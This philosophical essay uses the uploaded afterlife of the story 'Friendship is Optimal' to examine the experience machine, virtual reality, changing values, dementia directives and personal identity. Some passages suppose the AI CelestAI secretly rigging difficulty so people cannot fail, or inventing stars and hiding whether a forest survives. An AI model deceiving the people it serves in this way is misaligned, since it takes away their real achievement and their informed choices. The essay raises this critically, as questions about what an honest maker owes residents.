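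Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% of people would accept a machine, but 53% would accept a pill that gave similar pleasures. A pill changes how you feel about the world without replacing it, so this is some evidence that people object to losing contact with reality more than to artificial pleasure. The difference may also just be due to pills being more familiar than tanks.

Guido Löhr (2019) gave philosophers several versions of the experience machine thought experiment and found them only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers misread or resisted some part of the set-up, compared with 39% of the laypeople. One participant refused the machine because they couldn't ignore "my husband and son", although the instructions were to set such duties aside.

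De Brigard still holds that reality doesn't matter, as the title of *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) makes clear, but the surveys don't support a claim that strong. They suggest that the refusal Nozick relied on was partly a reaction to the tank, the upheaval and the abandoned relatives. They also suggest that many people care about reality, though a fair number of them would trade it for enough enjoyment.

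### Two lives that feel the same

Eden Lin's *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016) argues that we can use the experience machine thought experiment without asking who would plug in. As *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) describes it, we compare two people, A and B, whose lives feel exactly the same from beginning to end. B spends his whole life in an experience machine, and nobody outside cares about him or depends on him. If A's life goes better than B's, then how a life feels can't be all that matters. Neither person is making a choice, so neither can favor the status quo.

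One objection is that choosing A's life means giving up no satisfaction, so even a person who is 99% sure that only feelings matter should choose it, because it might be better. That explains a slight preference for A's life, but many people strongly prefer it. In Nozick's 1989 example, a person is very satisfied with their life, but the critics only pretend to admire their work, their partner is secretly unfaithful, and their children detest them. A parent who learned that their daughter would have this life and never find out would hardly think it was probably as good as any other.

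Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, suspect that we prefer A's life because A does some good in the world, which makes A more admirable but not better off. We can test this with a case in which A does no good for anyone. Suppose A spends forty years growing prize marrows that nobody else sees or eats, and B spends forty years falsely believing that he is doing the same. B still seems to have missed something, even if it is only growing real marrows.

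I think Lin's comparison succeeds and that felt satisfaction isn't all that matters. But the comparison doesn't show how much the other things matter, so we can't use it to decide whether a blissful simulation is better than an ordinary life outside.

### Are virtual things real?

Nozick set aside the question of whether the machine's experiences might themselves constitute a real world. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual worlds are real. On his view, a virtual object is a digital object, a pattern of data in a computer. A teapot in a shard is such a pattern. It stays in the cupboard when nobody is looking, and it can cause other things, such as a virtual puddle on the floor. If you know that the teapot is virtual, you aren't under an illusion about it. Chalmers concludes that life in a virtual world can in principle be as good as life outside. He thinks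 Nozick's machine is a poor guide to such a life because the machine's experiences are programmed in advance.

In *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?* (2019), Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman argued against an earlier statement of this view, saying that virtual objects are better understood as fictions. The data are real, but they aren't the objects they represent, just as the ink in a Sherlock Holmes story is real but isn't a detective. So a player who slays a virtual dragon has changed some data but hasn't killed anything. Chalmers can reply that the data behind the dragon, unlike ink, track what the player does and respond to it, which makes them much more like a thing in the world than like a description of one.

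Even if Chalmers is right that the teapot is real, it may not be what a person wanted. A painted tree on a stage is a real piece of wood, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a tree. Chalmers himself thinks that a virtual calculator is a real calculator, since all it has to do is calculate, but that a virtual kitten isn't a real kitten. So for each thing a person values, we have to ask whether a virtual version counts.

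The answer may differ between people in the same shard. Chalmers argues that if we have always lived in a simulation, our word "tree" has always referred to digital trees, and those are the trees we care about. Butterscotch, who has always lived in the simulation, can therefore have everything she means by an apple orchard. David may not, because he grew up with physical apples.

### What Equestria has that the tank lacks

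Nozick thought that a person on the machine would make no choices, but David makes them constantly. If he studies, he learns magic, and if he insults Butterscotch, she is hurt. This answers much of Nozick's worry that a person on the machine is an "indeterminate blob", because there are facts about how David behaves when things go badly, and so about what he is like.

How much satisfaction counts in a simulated world depends on who else is there. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* connects being a certain type of person with actions and affections that others can recognise. When David comforted Butterscotch in the game, she was still a puppet, so he helped nobody, though he may have shown that he was a kind person. Courage is harder to show in a simulation, because running into a burning barn takes less of it when the fire can't kill you.

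Nozick considered a shared machine, in which everyone floats in the same tank and receives a matching part of one illusion. He found it less objectionable but still objectionable, because he wanted a world that was both shared and actual. His objection seems too strong for a simulated world that contains real minds. If two uploads quarrel and make up, their reconciliation is real even though the room around them is simulated.

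Weijers's surveys give weak evidence of how much real choice matters. In an earlier round, he told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60% of 124 students chose it for Boris. When he later changed the wording so that people only felt they were making autonomous decisions, 55% did. A difference that small could easily be chance. No version offered both real choices and real company, as CelestAI does.

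### Which values can it fulfil?

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the drawback of the experience machine as losing the ability to satisfy your desires in the real world. An upload wouldn't necessarily lose that ability. It runs on a physical computer, and if the maker lets it communicate with the outside world, it can write letters, give money away or operate a robot in a laboratory. Its effects there are as real as those of anyone who works from home. Without that connection, the maker can only show the upload simulated effects or bring about real ones on its behalf, as Nozick's result machine would.

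| What the person values | Can a constructed world fulfil it? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding mathematics | Yes | A proof is valid wherever someone follows it |
| Skill at chess | Yes | The rules and the player's ability carry over completely |
| Skill at carpentry | Mostly | Whether simulated wood splits and warps as wood does |
| Being kind | Yes, in company | Whether anyone present can benefit |
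| Understanding the physical universe | Sometimes | Whether the maker lets in accurate observations |
| The survival of a particular forest | Not by itself | What happens to the forest |
| Helping people outside | Only with a line out | Whether the upload's actions reach them |
| Achievement | Disputed | How the maker controls success and failure |

Understanding appears twice because it depends on what you want to understand. Light Sparks can master the laws of magic, but CelestAI wrote them, so he is learning how CelestAI designed a system. This is real knowledge, like knowledge of chess openings. An astronomer wants to know about stars that nobody designed. CelestAI could give her a real telescope outside the simulation and pass on the images, but if it invents the stars, she spends her career studying its inventions. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, since not even CelestAI decides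 which theorems are true. A mathematician in a shard can therefore have the contact with something deeper that Nozick thought a constructed reality would rule out.

Some values have parts that belong in different rows. A doctor may enjoy diagnosis, take pride in her skill, and want sick people to get well. Since nobody in Equestria falls ill, the maker could give her puppet patients, but then she would use her skill without curing anyone. Or it could make minds that really suffer and let her treat them, but then it would have made people ill so that she could feel useful. She would probably be horrified if she found out. It may be best to give her puzzles as interesting as diagnosis and tell her that nobody needs a doctor.

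### When the maker sets the difficulty

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement involves a difficult process that competently brings about a result. The maker of a simulated world controls how difficult everything is, but that alone doesn't spoil an achievement, since people also set the difficulty of crosswords and climbing walls. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), called playing a game "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". We don't think less of a marathon because the runner could have taken a taxi to the finish. Suits thought that people in a utopia where nothing needed doing would spend their time playing games.

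What matters is whether success depends on the person. Suppose a unicorn casts a spell whenever skill plus effort is at least as great as the difficulty:

*s* + *e* ≥ *d*

Suppose Light Sparks has skill 5 and puts in effort 3, for a total of 8. If the maker has fixed the difficulty at 7, Light Sparks succeeds, but with effort 1 his total would have been 6 and he would have failed. Now suppose the maker instead always sets the difficulty one point below Light Sparks's total, so that he can't fail. With effort 3 he still faces a difficulty of 7 and succeeds, and this might feel identical to the first case. But with effort 1 he would have faced a difficulty of 5 and still succeeded.

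Racing games sometimes do something similar, slowing the computer's cars when the player falls behind. Players who notice tend to feel cheated, and I think they are right to. They wanted to win by driving well, and the game has made good driving unnecessary.

A maker that can read minds can instead predict that Light Sparks will reach 8, set the difficulty at 7 in advance, and then leave it alone. The maker knows he will succeed, but he would still have failed if he had tried less hard. A good piano teacher does much the same when she picks a piece that her pupil can just manage. The teacher might be wrong and CelestAI is very unlikely to be, but your success is no less yours because someone else knew it would happen. So I would count the spell as an achievement. It wouldn't satisfy people who want to test themselves against a world that nobody has arranged for them, as some sailors and mountaineers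 do, because the maker would choose even a storm with them in mind.

The story doesn't specify which method CelestAI uses. Learning from scratch suggests that the difficulties are fixed or well predicted. But if CelestAI counts only what it finds in people's minds, it has no reason to avoid using the racing-game method on anyone who won't notice.

### If the residents know

People in Nozick's machine forget that they entered it, and so does Boris, which has led some philosophers to worry that the person who enters doesn't survive. Christopher Belshaw pointed out that an ordinary person who suddenly wrote like Proust would find it odd, so the machine might have to alter much of their memory to keep them convinced. But uploads in Equestria remember signing up and know they are in a constructed world. When David sees a castle, he needn't have any false beliefs about what it is.

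De Brigard's recent chapter mentions Second Life, an online virtual world, as a place where people find meaning in simulated experiences. Its users know that it is simulated, so their experience is better evidence about Equestria than about the tank. But they can log off, and many of the characters they meet are controlled by real people. Their enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence about living forever in Equestria, where the maker controls everything.

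Someone can also know that their world is constructed without knowing how its maker runs it. David knows that CelestAI designed his shard, but he may not know whether the pony at the next table has a mind, whether his last spell could have failed, or whether the forest near his old house is still standing. Each of these affects whether one of his values is fulfilled, and he can't work out any of them just from knowing that he lives in Equestria. An honest maker would have to tell him these things when he asked, and perhaps offer to tell him when he hadn't thought to ask.

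A resident who learned that the forest was gone would grieve for it. In time she might come to love the trees in her shard and hardly think about the old ones. By then she would be satisfied without being deceived, though the forest she cared about when she uploaded would still be gone.

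## Should the values held before death count, or those held afterwards?

The resident who came to love the trees in her shard did so without being deceived or having her mind edited. Her affections changed, as people's often do when they emigrate. Her afterlife is going well by her later values, but she has lost something by her earlier ones. Even if we assume that she is the same person throughout, and that the maker leaves her values to change by themselves, we still have to decide which values to use to judge how well things have gone for her.

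### The roller coaster

The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. At fifty, he no longer wants to. Hardly anyone thinks his family should buy him a ticket for the sake of the boy he was. Brandt came to see this as a serious problem for the desire theory, since the boy did want the ride and his family could still satisfy that desire.

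A child's whim is easy to dismiss, but Heathwood has a version with an adult's desire. A man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week before the party his taste changes permanently to easy listening. Rock and roll would be the wrong music for him, even though he wanted it for decades and has wanted easy listening for only a week.

Going only by what someone wants now doesn't help. In Heathwood's other example, a person wants pushpin, an old children's game, but will lose interest tomorrow and want poetry for the rest of his life. A permanent supply of pushpin would satisfy his present desire and do him very little good. One solution Heathwood considers is to count a desire only if the person gets the thing while still wanting it. On this view, the birthday party should have easy listening, the other man should get poetry, and the values an upload held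 before death stop counting as soon as the upload loses them.

### Desires that don't expire

Many desires have an unspoken condition. The man who looks forward to rock and roll assumes that he will still like it, and he would probably change the plan if he knew that he wouldn't. Similarly, Ada wants to play the cello for as long as she loves playing. But her desire for her son to do well has no such condition. If someone had told her before she uploaded that she would one day stop caring about him, she would have been horrified and tried to prevent it, rather than concluding that his misery would be fine from then on.

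In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist (2007) writes that he wants to be honest in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and doesn't care. He thinks people's ideals are typically like this. The birthday cases therefore don't prove that past desires never count, because the desires in them may have been conditional on the person still having them when the birthday came.

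Even so, it's not clear that fulfilling an old unconditional desire does the person any good. When Parfit was young, he wanted to be a poet, whether or not he went on wanting it. Once the desire had gone, he found it hard to believe that it still gave him a reason to write poems. Ideals raise a further difficulty, because people who give one up usually think they were wrong to hold it. A former revolutionary who now believes that the revolution would be a disaster would be puzzled to hear that its success would benefit her.

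Past desires seem to matter more when people have built part of their lives around them. Suppose a woman spends thirty years trying to clean up a river and then loses interest in it. Ten years later, the river recovers because of her work. She may not care, but the recovery seems to affect how well those thirty years went. Donald Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that satisfying desires a person no longer has can affect their well-being.

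It's hard to say when the woman would receive this benefit, since she doesn't care about the river by the time it recovers. Dale Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, considers a man who wants in 2010 to climb Everest in 2012, loses the desire in 2011, and comes to dread the climb. In 2012, someone forces him up the mountain. Dorsey thinks a desire theorist should say that fulfilling a desire benefits people at the times they have it, so the man's life in 2010 goes better because of what happens in 2012. This needn't involve changing the past. A prediction made in 2010 can likewise be correct because of something that happens later.

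Dorsey's answer works well in the river case, because it places the benefit in the years when the woman worked for it. It is less convincing in the Everest case, where the man suffers in 2012 so that his younger self can have had a fulfilled desire. A past desire may count for something and still not be worth that much fear and frostbite.

People sometimes make vows to try to settle such conflicts in advance. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and expects to become more conservative with age. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. Years later, he begs her to revoke it. She has good reasons to refuse, including her promise and the benefit to the peasants, but these don't show that refusing is good for him. Similarly, if Ada promised her son that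 she would call every Sunday, she still owes him the calls after she has stopped wanting to make them, whether or not they are good for her.

### The atheist and the priest

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) discusses a case that Brandt attributed to Parfit and Griffin. Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and values facing death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and comes to want a priest. If past values never count, he should call one, which many people find hard to accept.

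Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't really changed and that terror is making him act against them, as a box of chocolates might tempt someone who still cares more about their health. He compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* at the Vatican, when she thinks she has many years to live. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she asks for a priest. We are much more willing to let her have one, because her new values seem to be really hers.

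So we can sympathise with Bill's lifelong atheism without giving any weight to values he has lost. But a maker would need to distinguish values someone has lost from those that fear or exhaustion has temporarily overridden. Lars had been drinking when he agreed to upload, and what he said that evening may not have reflected what he valued, even at the time.

### Debts to an earlier self

Pettigrew thinks past values sometimes count, but for a different reason. He imagines Roshni, whose grandmother worked long hours in a hard job to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling. Later, the grandmother put aside her painting and walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. After her grandmother's death, Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but goes because her grandmother wanted her to. This seems a sensible reason, even though her grandmother will never know.

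Pettigrew then asks us to think about a person's earlier self in the same way. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician. She practised when she would rather have been with her friends, and worked hard at school so she could support herself. Two weeks ago she stopped caring about music, and now she wants to study physics. She couldn't have got her place at university without the work her earlier self did for music. Pettigrew thinks she is therefore permitted to give that self's wishes some weight when friends invite her to join a band. He also argues for the stronger claim that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices by their past selves are obliged to give those selves' preferences some weight.

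One objection is that Roshni's grandmother never changed her mind, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that we can think of a person as a series of selves. On this view, the younger Blandine never gave up music but ceased to exist while still loving it, much as the grandmother died still wanting Roshni to have an education.

The analogy has another problem. Pettigrew says that a sacrifice made in the hope of compensation is only an investment and creates no obligation, because he wants to prevent people from doing others favours to put them in their debt. But the young Blandine practised because she hoped to become a musician, which looks like an investment. Pettigrew could answer that the selves who practised would never have received the reward, since a later self would have been on stage. But most people who practise the piano think they are doing it for themselves. The argument from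 sacrifice is strong only for people who naturally think of their past selves almost as other people.

If we accept the argument, Ada has a debt of this kind. Her earlier self spent years on the theorem, often when she would rather have been doing something else, and any later Ada who finishes it will be using that work. So even if a later Ada no longer cares about her son, she has some reason to consider what her earlier self wanted for him.

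### Ada's second calculation

Pettigrew first encountered the problem when he was deciding whether to adopt a child, which he ultimately didn't do. In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (2023), he recalls that he probably preferred to remain child-free, but knew there was a decent chance he would prefer being a parent once he was one. He compares a person to a university department whose members take turns as its head. Whoever is in charge may give extra weight to their own projects, but should also consider the other members.

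His proposal is to take a weighted average of what a person's different selves value. Slightly simplified, the formula for the worth of an option *a* is:

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*ₐ(*s*) × Σᵢ *α*ᵢ × *U*ᵢ,ₐ(*s*)

Here, *P*ₐ(*s*) is how likely the situation *s* is if the person chooses *a*. *U*ᵢ,ₐ(*s*) is how good that situation is by the values the person would have at time *i* if they chose *a*, and *α*ᵢ is the weight given to those values. If we know what will happen and consider only one set of prior values and one set of later ones, this becomes:

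*V* = *w* × (score by prior values) + (1 − *w*) × (score by later values)

The weight *w* ranges from 0, where only later values count, to 1, where only prior values count.

Suppose the maker is honest with Ada this time and lets her talk to her real son. If she stays in touch, her help gets him back on his feet, but this takes so much time and attention that she never proves her theorem. She still has her friends, whom we count as real friends, and her cello. With the weights from her first calculation, she scores 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. Her values don't change, so her score by later values is also 0.7, and the total is 0.7 whatever *w* is.

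Or she can withdraw. Then she proves the theorem, but her son remains miserable, so her score by prior values is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. After some years without speaking to him, she stops caring how he is. Her other three values now make up everything she cares about. If we rescale their weights to add up to 1, the theorem has 0.5, her friends 0.333 and the cello 0.167. She has all of them, so she scores 1.0 by her later values, and the total is:

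0.6*w* + 1.0(1 − *w*) = 1 − 0.4*w*

Staying in touch is better if 0.7 is greater than 1 − 0.4*w*, which means *w* must be greater than 0.75. Ada's prior values therefore need more than three times the weight of her later ones. This is a demanding condition, and the main views about changing values differ greatly on it.

| View | *w* | Staying in touch | Withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only values held at the time of the choice count | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
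| Only values held while living with the result count | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Prior and later values count equally | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Every year counts equally, with 60 years before the change and 600 after | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.96 |
| The weights vary from case to case | 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 to 0.6 |

If only the values Ada holds at the time count, she should stay in touch when she first chooses. But if she withdraws anyway and looks back once her values have changed, the same view implies that she did the right thing. That may be acceptable in a theory of rational choice, but it's less helpful for judging how well her life has gone, since the answer depends on when we ask.

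Counting only the values a person holds while living with the result gives a more stable answer, but it rewards people for letting their surroundings mould them. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri has to choose between working in conservation and joining the police. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, so she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her future values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If only later values matter, she should join the police, even though the difference is tiny.

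Treating every time equally sounds fairer, but it would eventually give almost no weight to what Equestria's residents valued before they uploaded. Philip Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always acted so as to best coordinate and satisfy their past, present and future desires. The past is a substantial part of an ordinary life, but not of a very long afterlife. If Ada held her prior values for sixty years and every year counts equally, staying in touch is better only if her later values last for less than twenty. It would be strange if neglecting her son became better for Ada merely because she neglected him for longer.

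Pettigrew doesn't think reason requires equal weights. A person who had to give all their selves an equal say could end up alienated from their own decisions. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected with you through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices one of you has made for the other. This gives Ada some protection when she chooses, because the more withdrawing would change her, the less she needs to care about how satisfied she would be afterwards. But once she has changed, the same reasoning gives less weight to her prior values, because her earlier self is now the distant one. So his view leaves Ada to choose *w*, and the choice is different before and after she changes.

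### Who judges the life that never happens?

The calculation judged staying in touch by the values Ada would have if she stayed in touch. We could instead judge both options by the values she would have after withdrawing. Her son's success would then add nothing to the score for staying, and the missing theorem would cost her half of everything she cared about. She would have only her friends and her cello, for a score of 0.333 + 0.167 = 0.5. The total for staying in touch becomes:

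0.7*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 0.2*w*

This is greater than 1 − 0.4*w* only if *w* is greater than 0.833. For any *w* between 0.75 and 0.833, the two methods give different answers. For example, if *w* is 0.8, withdrawing is worth 0.68, while staying in touch is worth 0.7 by the first method and 0.66 by the second.

The second method counts the objections of someone who would never exist. If Ada stays in touch with her son, she never becomes the person who is indifferent to him and heartbroken about the theorem. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist argues that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you should do for your own good.

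His later article gives a simple case in support of this. Suppose a person would detest her life if she led the first of two lives, and would love it if she led the second. We can represent her attitudes with numbers:

| | How she rates the first life | How she rates the second life |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads the first | −20 | −20 |
| If she leads the second | 20 | 20 |

She would be indifferent between the two lives whichever one she led. But the second is obviously better for her, because she would love living it and the self who would have detested it wouldn't exist. Bykvist concludes that each possible self should judge only the life it leads, so we should compare the −20 in the top left with the 20 in the bottom right.

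Bykvist's view has the surprising implication that one life can be better for you even if you would prefer the other whichever you led. If the top row were changed to 0 and −2, and the bottom row to 8 and 6, the person would prefer the first life either way. But she would be indifferent to the first life while leading it, and would be glad of the second, so he says the second is better. She may spend the second life thinking that she missed something even better, but she would still like the life she had. That seems more sensible than condemning her to a life she would be indifferent to.

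If Bykvist is right, 0.75 is the correct threshold for Ada, because her values change only if she withdraws. But if her love for her son were going to fade whatever she did, she would have the same later values in both futures, and 0.833 would be correct. A maker therefore needs to know what causes a change in values as well as what the change will be. The difference between the thresholds doesn't determine *w*, however. Bykvist's article sets aside conflicts between different times by assuming that people's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life.

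Rescaling Ada's weights matters much more than the choice between these two methods. Without it, the later Ada's weights would total 0.6, as would her score, and staying in touch would be better for any *w*. Rescaling assumes that someone who cares about three things and has them all is as well off as someone who cares about four and has them all. This may be right if Ada's feeling for her son has shifted to her mathematics and her friends. It's harder to believe if she loves them no more than before and just cares about fewer things. Rescaling would also give a score of 1.0 to an upload who had lost every interest except warm baths and could have those.

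Bykvist thinks we can compare the strength of different people's attitudes, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how strongly each self prefers a thing to something it is indifferent to. A maker that can read minds might be able to do this for Ada. If the theorem matters to her no more than it did before, her later score should stay near 0.6, and her contentment isn't a good reason to think that withdrawing was better for her.

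### The nearest real case

Nobody has seen an upload's values change, but doctors and families face something similar when a person has dementia. People can write an *advance directive* stating how they want to be treated if they become unable to decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two standards for whoever decides on their behalf: *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have if they were able, and *best interests*, which means deciding according to what would be good for them. Following a decision the patient made earlier for this situation respects what philosophers call their *precedent autonomy*.

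The best-known case involves Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her wrote that she was one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and a mystery novel whose plot she couldn't have followed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what we should do if Margo had years earlier signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia.

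Dworkin argued that we should follow the directive. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a person's life a success. Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives* explains that Dworkin held that people are worse off when their critical interests aren't satisfied, and he generally gave these interests priority. He thought that Margo could no longer form critical interests because she had lost her sense of her life as a whole. The ones she formed before her illness were therefore the only ones she had, and letting her live on like this went against them.

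The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, and thought the patient's current interests should come first. She argued that many people don't have a plan for their lives and take things as they come. Those who sign directives may know little about what having dementia is like, and after a certain point they can't change their minds. Margo is enjoying her days, and would gain nothing she could understand if her doctors let her die.

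In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's assumptions that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. On her view, a person can value something without being able to survey their whole life. They have to think that it's worth caring about and that it would be a mistake to stop. For example, a woman who doesn't know what year it is may still care about being useful. If she feels ashamed when the nurses won't let her clear the table, she has lost more than a pleasant activity. Her present concerns count as values, just as her earlier ones do, so the earlier ones don't automatically take priority.

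In his essay on dementia, Pettigrew separates beliefs from desires. Dementia makes people worse at predicting what will happen if they get what they ask for. That is a good reason to help them with the consequences, but it doesn't make what they want less legitimate. For twenty years, Pettigrew has helped run an evening club for adults with cognitive and learning disabilities. The helpers there support people in getting what they want and aren't tempted to choose different goals for them. He suspects that we treat people with dementia differently because we compare them with who they used to be.

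He also defends some preferences that people form when their options shrink. Someone with fewer things to do may pay closer attention to what is good about them. This may be true even of a former lawyer whom we may pity for now seeming to value nothing more than colouring in pictures and dancing to a stereo. The resident who came to love the trees in her shard may have done the same. Her new love needn't be a poor substitute for the old one, even though she might never have developed it if the forest had still been there.

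The subject of the directive matters. Pettigrew thinks the earlier selves who built up an estate may have some claim over who inherits it. He is less sure that a lifelong vegetarian can bind her later self to refuse meat, even though she gave up some pleasure to live by her principles. Wayne Shelton and colleagues use the debate between Dworkin and Dresser to argue that directives should have less influence on decisions about feeding patients with dementia than people often assume. The stakes are highest when the directive asks for death, since following it leaves no later self to object. *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) discusses a Dutch euthanasia case of this kind.

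The arguments on both sides of the debate about dementia support letting an upload revise what it wanted before it died. Dworkin gave the earlier Margo authority because he thought the later one couldn't form critical interests. But an upload can still think about its whole life, and CelestAI can even improve its memory and intelligence. Ada can prove theorems she couldn't have proved before, so there's no reason to think she can't decide what matters to her. Dresser's worry about ignorance also favours an upload's later values, since people who haven't uploaded know even less about the afterlife than healthy people know about dementia.

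This makes later values the better starting point, but it matters how people came to have them. Ada stopped caring about her son because she stopped calling him, not because she learned that he was cruel and dishonest. She hasn't discovered that she was wrong to love him, and she might care again if she spoke to him for an hour. Her earlier values therefore deserve more weight than if she had thought about them and rejected them.

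The maker doesn't have to choose a value of *w* for Ada. Before she uploads, she could write her later self a letter about her son and ask the maker to deliver it if she goes a year without calling him. She might read it and call him. If she finds out how he is, remembers what he meant to her and still prefers to work on her theorem, it's hard to argue that her life is going badly for her, even if she is treating her son badly.

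## If the upload is not the person who died, can that person's values still be fulfilled?

Ada assumes in her letter that she will be the one who reads it. The upload will think she is Ada, since she will remember choosing the words. But the procedure in the story destroys the brain and runs a copy of it, so perhaps Ada dies at the center and somebody else wakes up with her memories. Some of the story's readers worried about this in their comments. The Eldraeverse post *Friendship is Optimal* dismisses them as "wibbling", but most philosophers seem to share the worry.

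*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of philosophers on whether a person survives having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. Of about 1,000 who answered, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death and 27.5% towards survival. The survey also covered a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, and opinion was more evenly split, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival. The teletransporter produces a living brain, so hardly anyone would doubt that the new person has feelings. Some of the extra pessimism about uploading therefore probably comes from doubt that a computer can feel anything, rather than doubt that a copy is the same person.

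### What would make the upload Ada?

A copy can match you exactly without being you. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. So to be Ada, the upload needs some connection with her besides resemblance, and philosophers disagree about what that connection is.

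On the *psychological* view, which 43.7% of the surveyed philosophers accepted or leaned towards, continuity of mind makes someone the same person over time. Ada remembers much of what she did yesterday and carries out plans she made then, and overlapping links like these stretch back to her childhood. On the *biological* view, which 19.1% favoured, a person lasts only as long as their living brain or body. Another 14.9% favoured a *further fact* beyond mind and body, such as a soul.

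Parfit thought the question of identity mattered less than it seems to. He imagined a range of operations that replace more and more of your cells, and your memories and character with them. You would plainly survive the mildest operation, while the most drastic would leave somebody else in your place. For operations in the middle, he thought we could know everything that had happened and still have no answer to whether the patient was you, because there would be nothing more to find out. Stanford University's *Never forget where you came from* summarises his conclusion that if anything justifies our special concern for our own future selves, it is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called *relation R*, rather than identity itself.

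### Destroying the brain

In one possible method Chalmers describes, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer. On the psychological view, Ada can survive this, because the upload's memories and plans come from hers through the scan. On the biological view, she is dead and the upload is her replacement. If Parfit is right, she has a future about as good as survival, whatever we call it.

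Chalmers gives an argument that the upload is not the person who died. Suppose the machine scans Ada without harming her. She goes home to her son, while an upload with her memories wakes up in Equestria. It's natural to say that Ada is the one who went home. But if the upload isn't Ada then, it's hard to see how destroying her brain could turn the upload into her, since the upload would be exactly the same either way.

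Some philosophers reply that a person survives as whoever is most closely related to them afterwards. On this view, Ada's living body is the better candidate while it exists, and the upload is Ada only if the body is gone. Whether the upload is Ada then depends on what happens to something other than the upload, which many people find unacceptable. Chalmers prefers a reply based on Parfit, in which Ada continues as both the woman who goes home and the upload if the scan leaves her unharmed, even if neither is strictly identical with her.

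### Replacing it a little at a time

Suppose a surgeon replaces 1% of Ada's brain every month with circuits that do exactly what the old cells did. After 100 months no living brain tissue is left, but she has kept talking to her son the whole time. It's hard to believe that any single month's operation killed her, and if none of them did, she is still there at the end. Chalmers then shortens the process from years to hours, minutes and seconds. If she survives each of these faster versions, perhaps she also survives having the whole brain replaced at once.

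Chalmers uses the same case to argue that an upload would be conscious. If Ada's consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to either vanish when one tiny part was replaced or fade while she kept insisting that everything looked as vivid as ever. He finds both very implausible. The argument assumes that a circuit can copy everything relevant that a brain cell does, which nobody has shown.

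The argument for survival resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy the heap but removing them all does. Someone who holds the biological view can say that Ada dies gradually, with no exact moment of death. Another reply accepts that she survives the slow version but denies that she survives the instant one, because only the slow version has the half-replaced brains in between that preserve her identity. Chalmers regards this second reply as the pessimist's best answer.

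He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is survival and says he would be happy to undergo it, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. CelestAI is presumably capable enough to offer the gradual procedure, and it would be worth considerable trouble to the customer even if the upload felt the same afterwards either way.

### Two copies from one scan

A maker could also run the same scan twice. If Ada is identical with both copies, the copies must be identical with each other. But they are in different places, and within an hour one has heard a joke that the other hasn't. A critic of uploading in Mind Matters (2025) uses a similar example to argue that a person can't simply be a pattern of information. In the example, a man called Smith is still stuck in his ageing body, and two uploads have equal claims to be him.

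Defenders of the psychological view can add that continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. But then Ada would survive if the maker started one copy and die if it also started a second on a computer in the next room, which would be very strange. Parfit took cases like this to show that identity isn't what matters, because if each copy's future contains everything Ada could want from survival, having two can't be as bad as having none. The copies would have practical problems, such as which of them gets Ada's savings and which takes her son's calls on Sundays, but she needn't dread these problems as she would dread death.

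*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* turns Parfit's view against uploading, arguing that uploading can preserve a person only if identity is just a matter of certain psychological or physical patterns, but that survival matters in the way people suppose only if identity is something more. So an upload either isn't you or doesn't give you what you hoped for from survival. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because if identity is only a matter of patterns, living until next Tuesday in the ordinary way doesn't give you anything deeper either. People who find ordinary survival worth having could reasonably find uploading worth having too.

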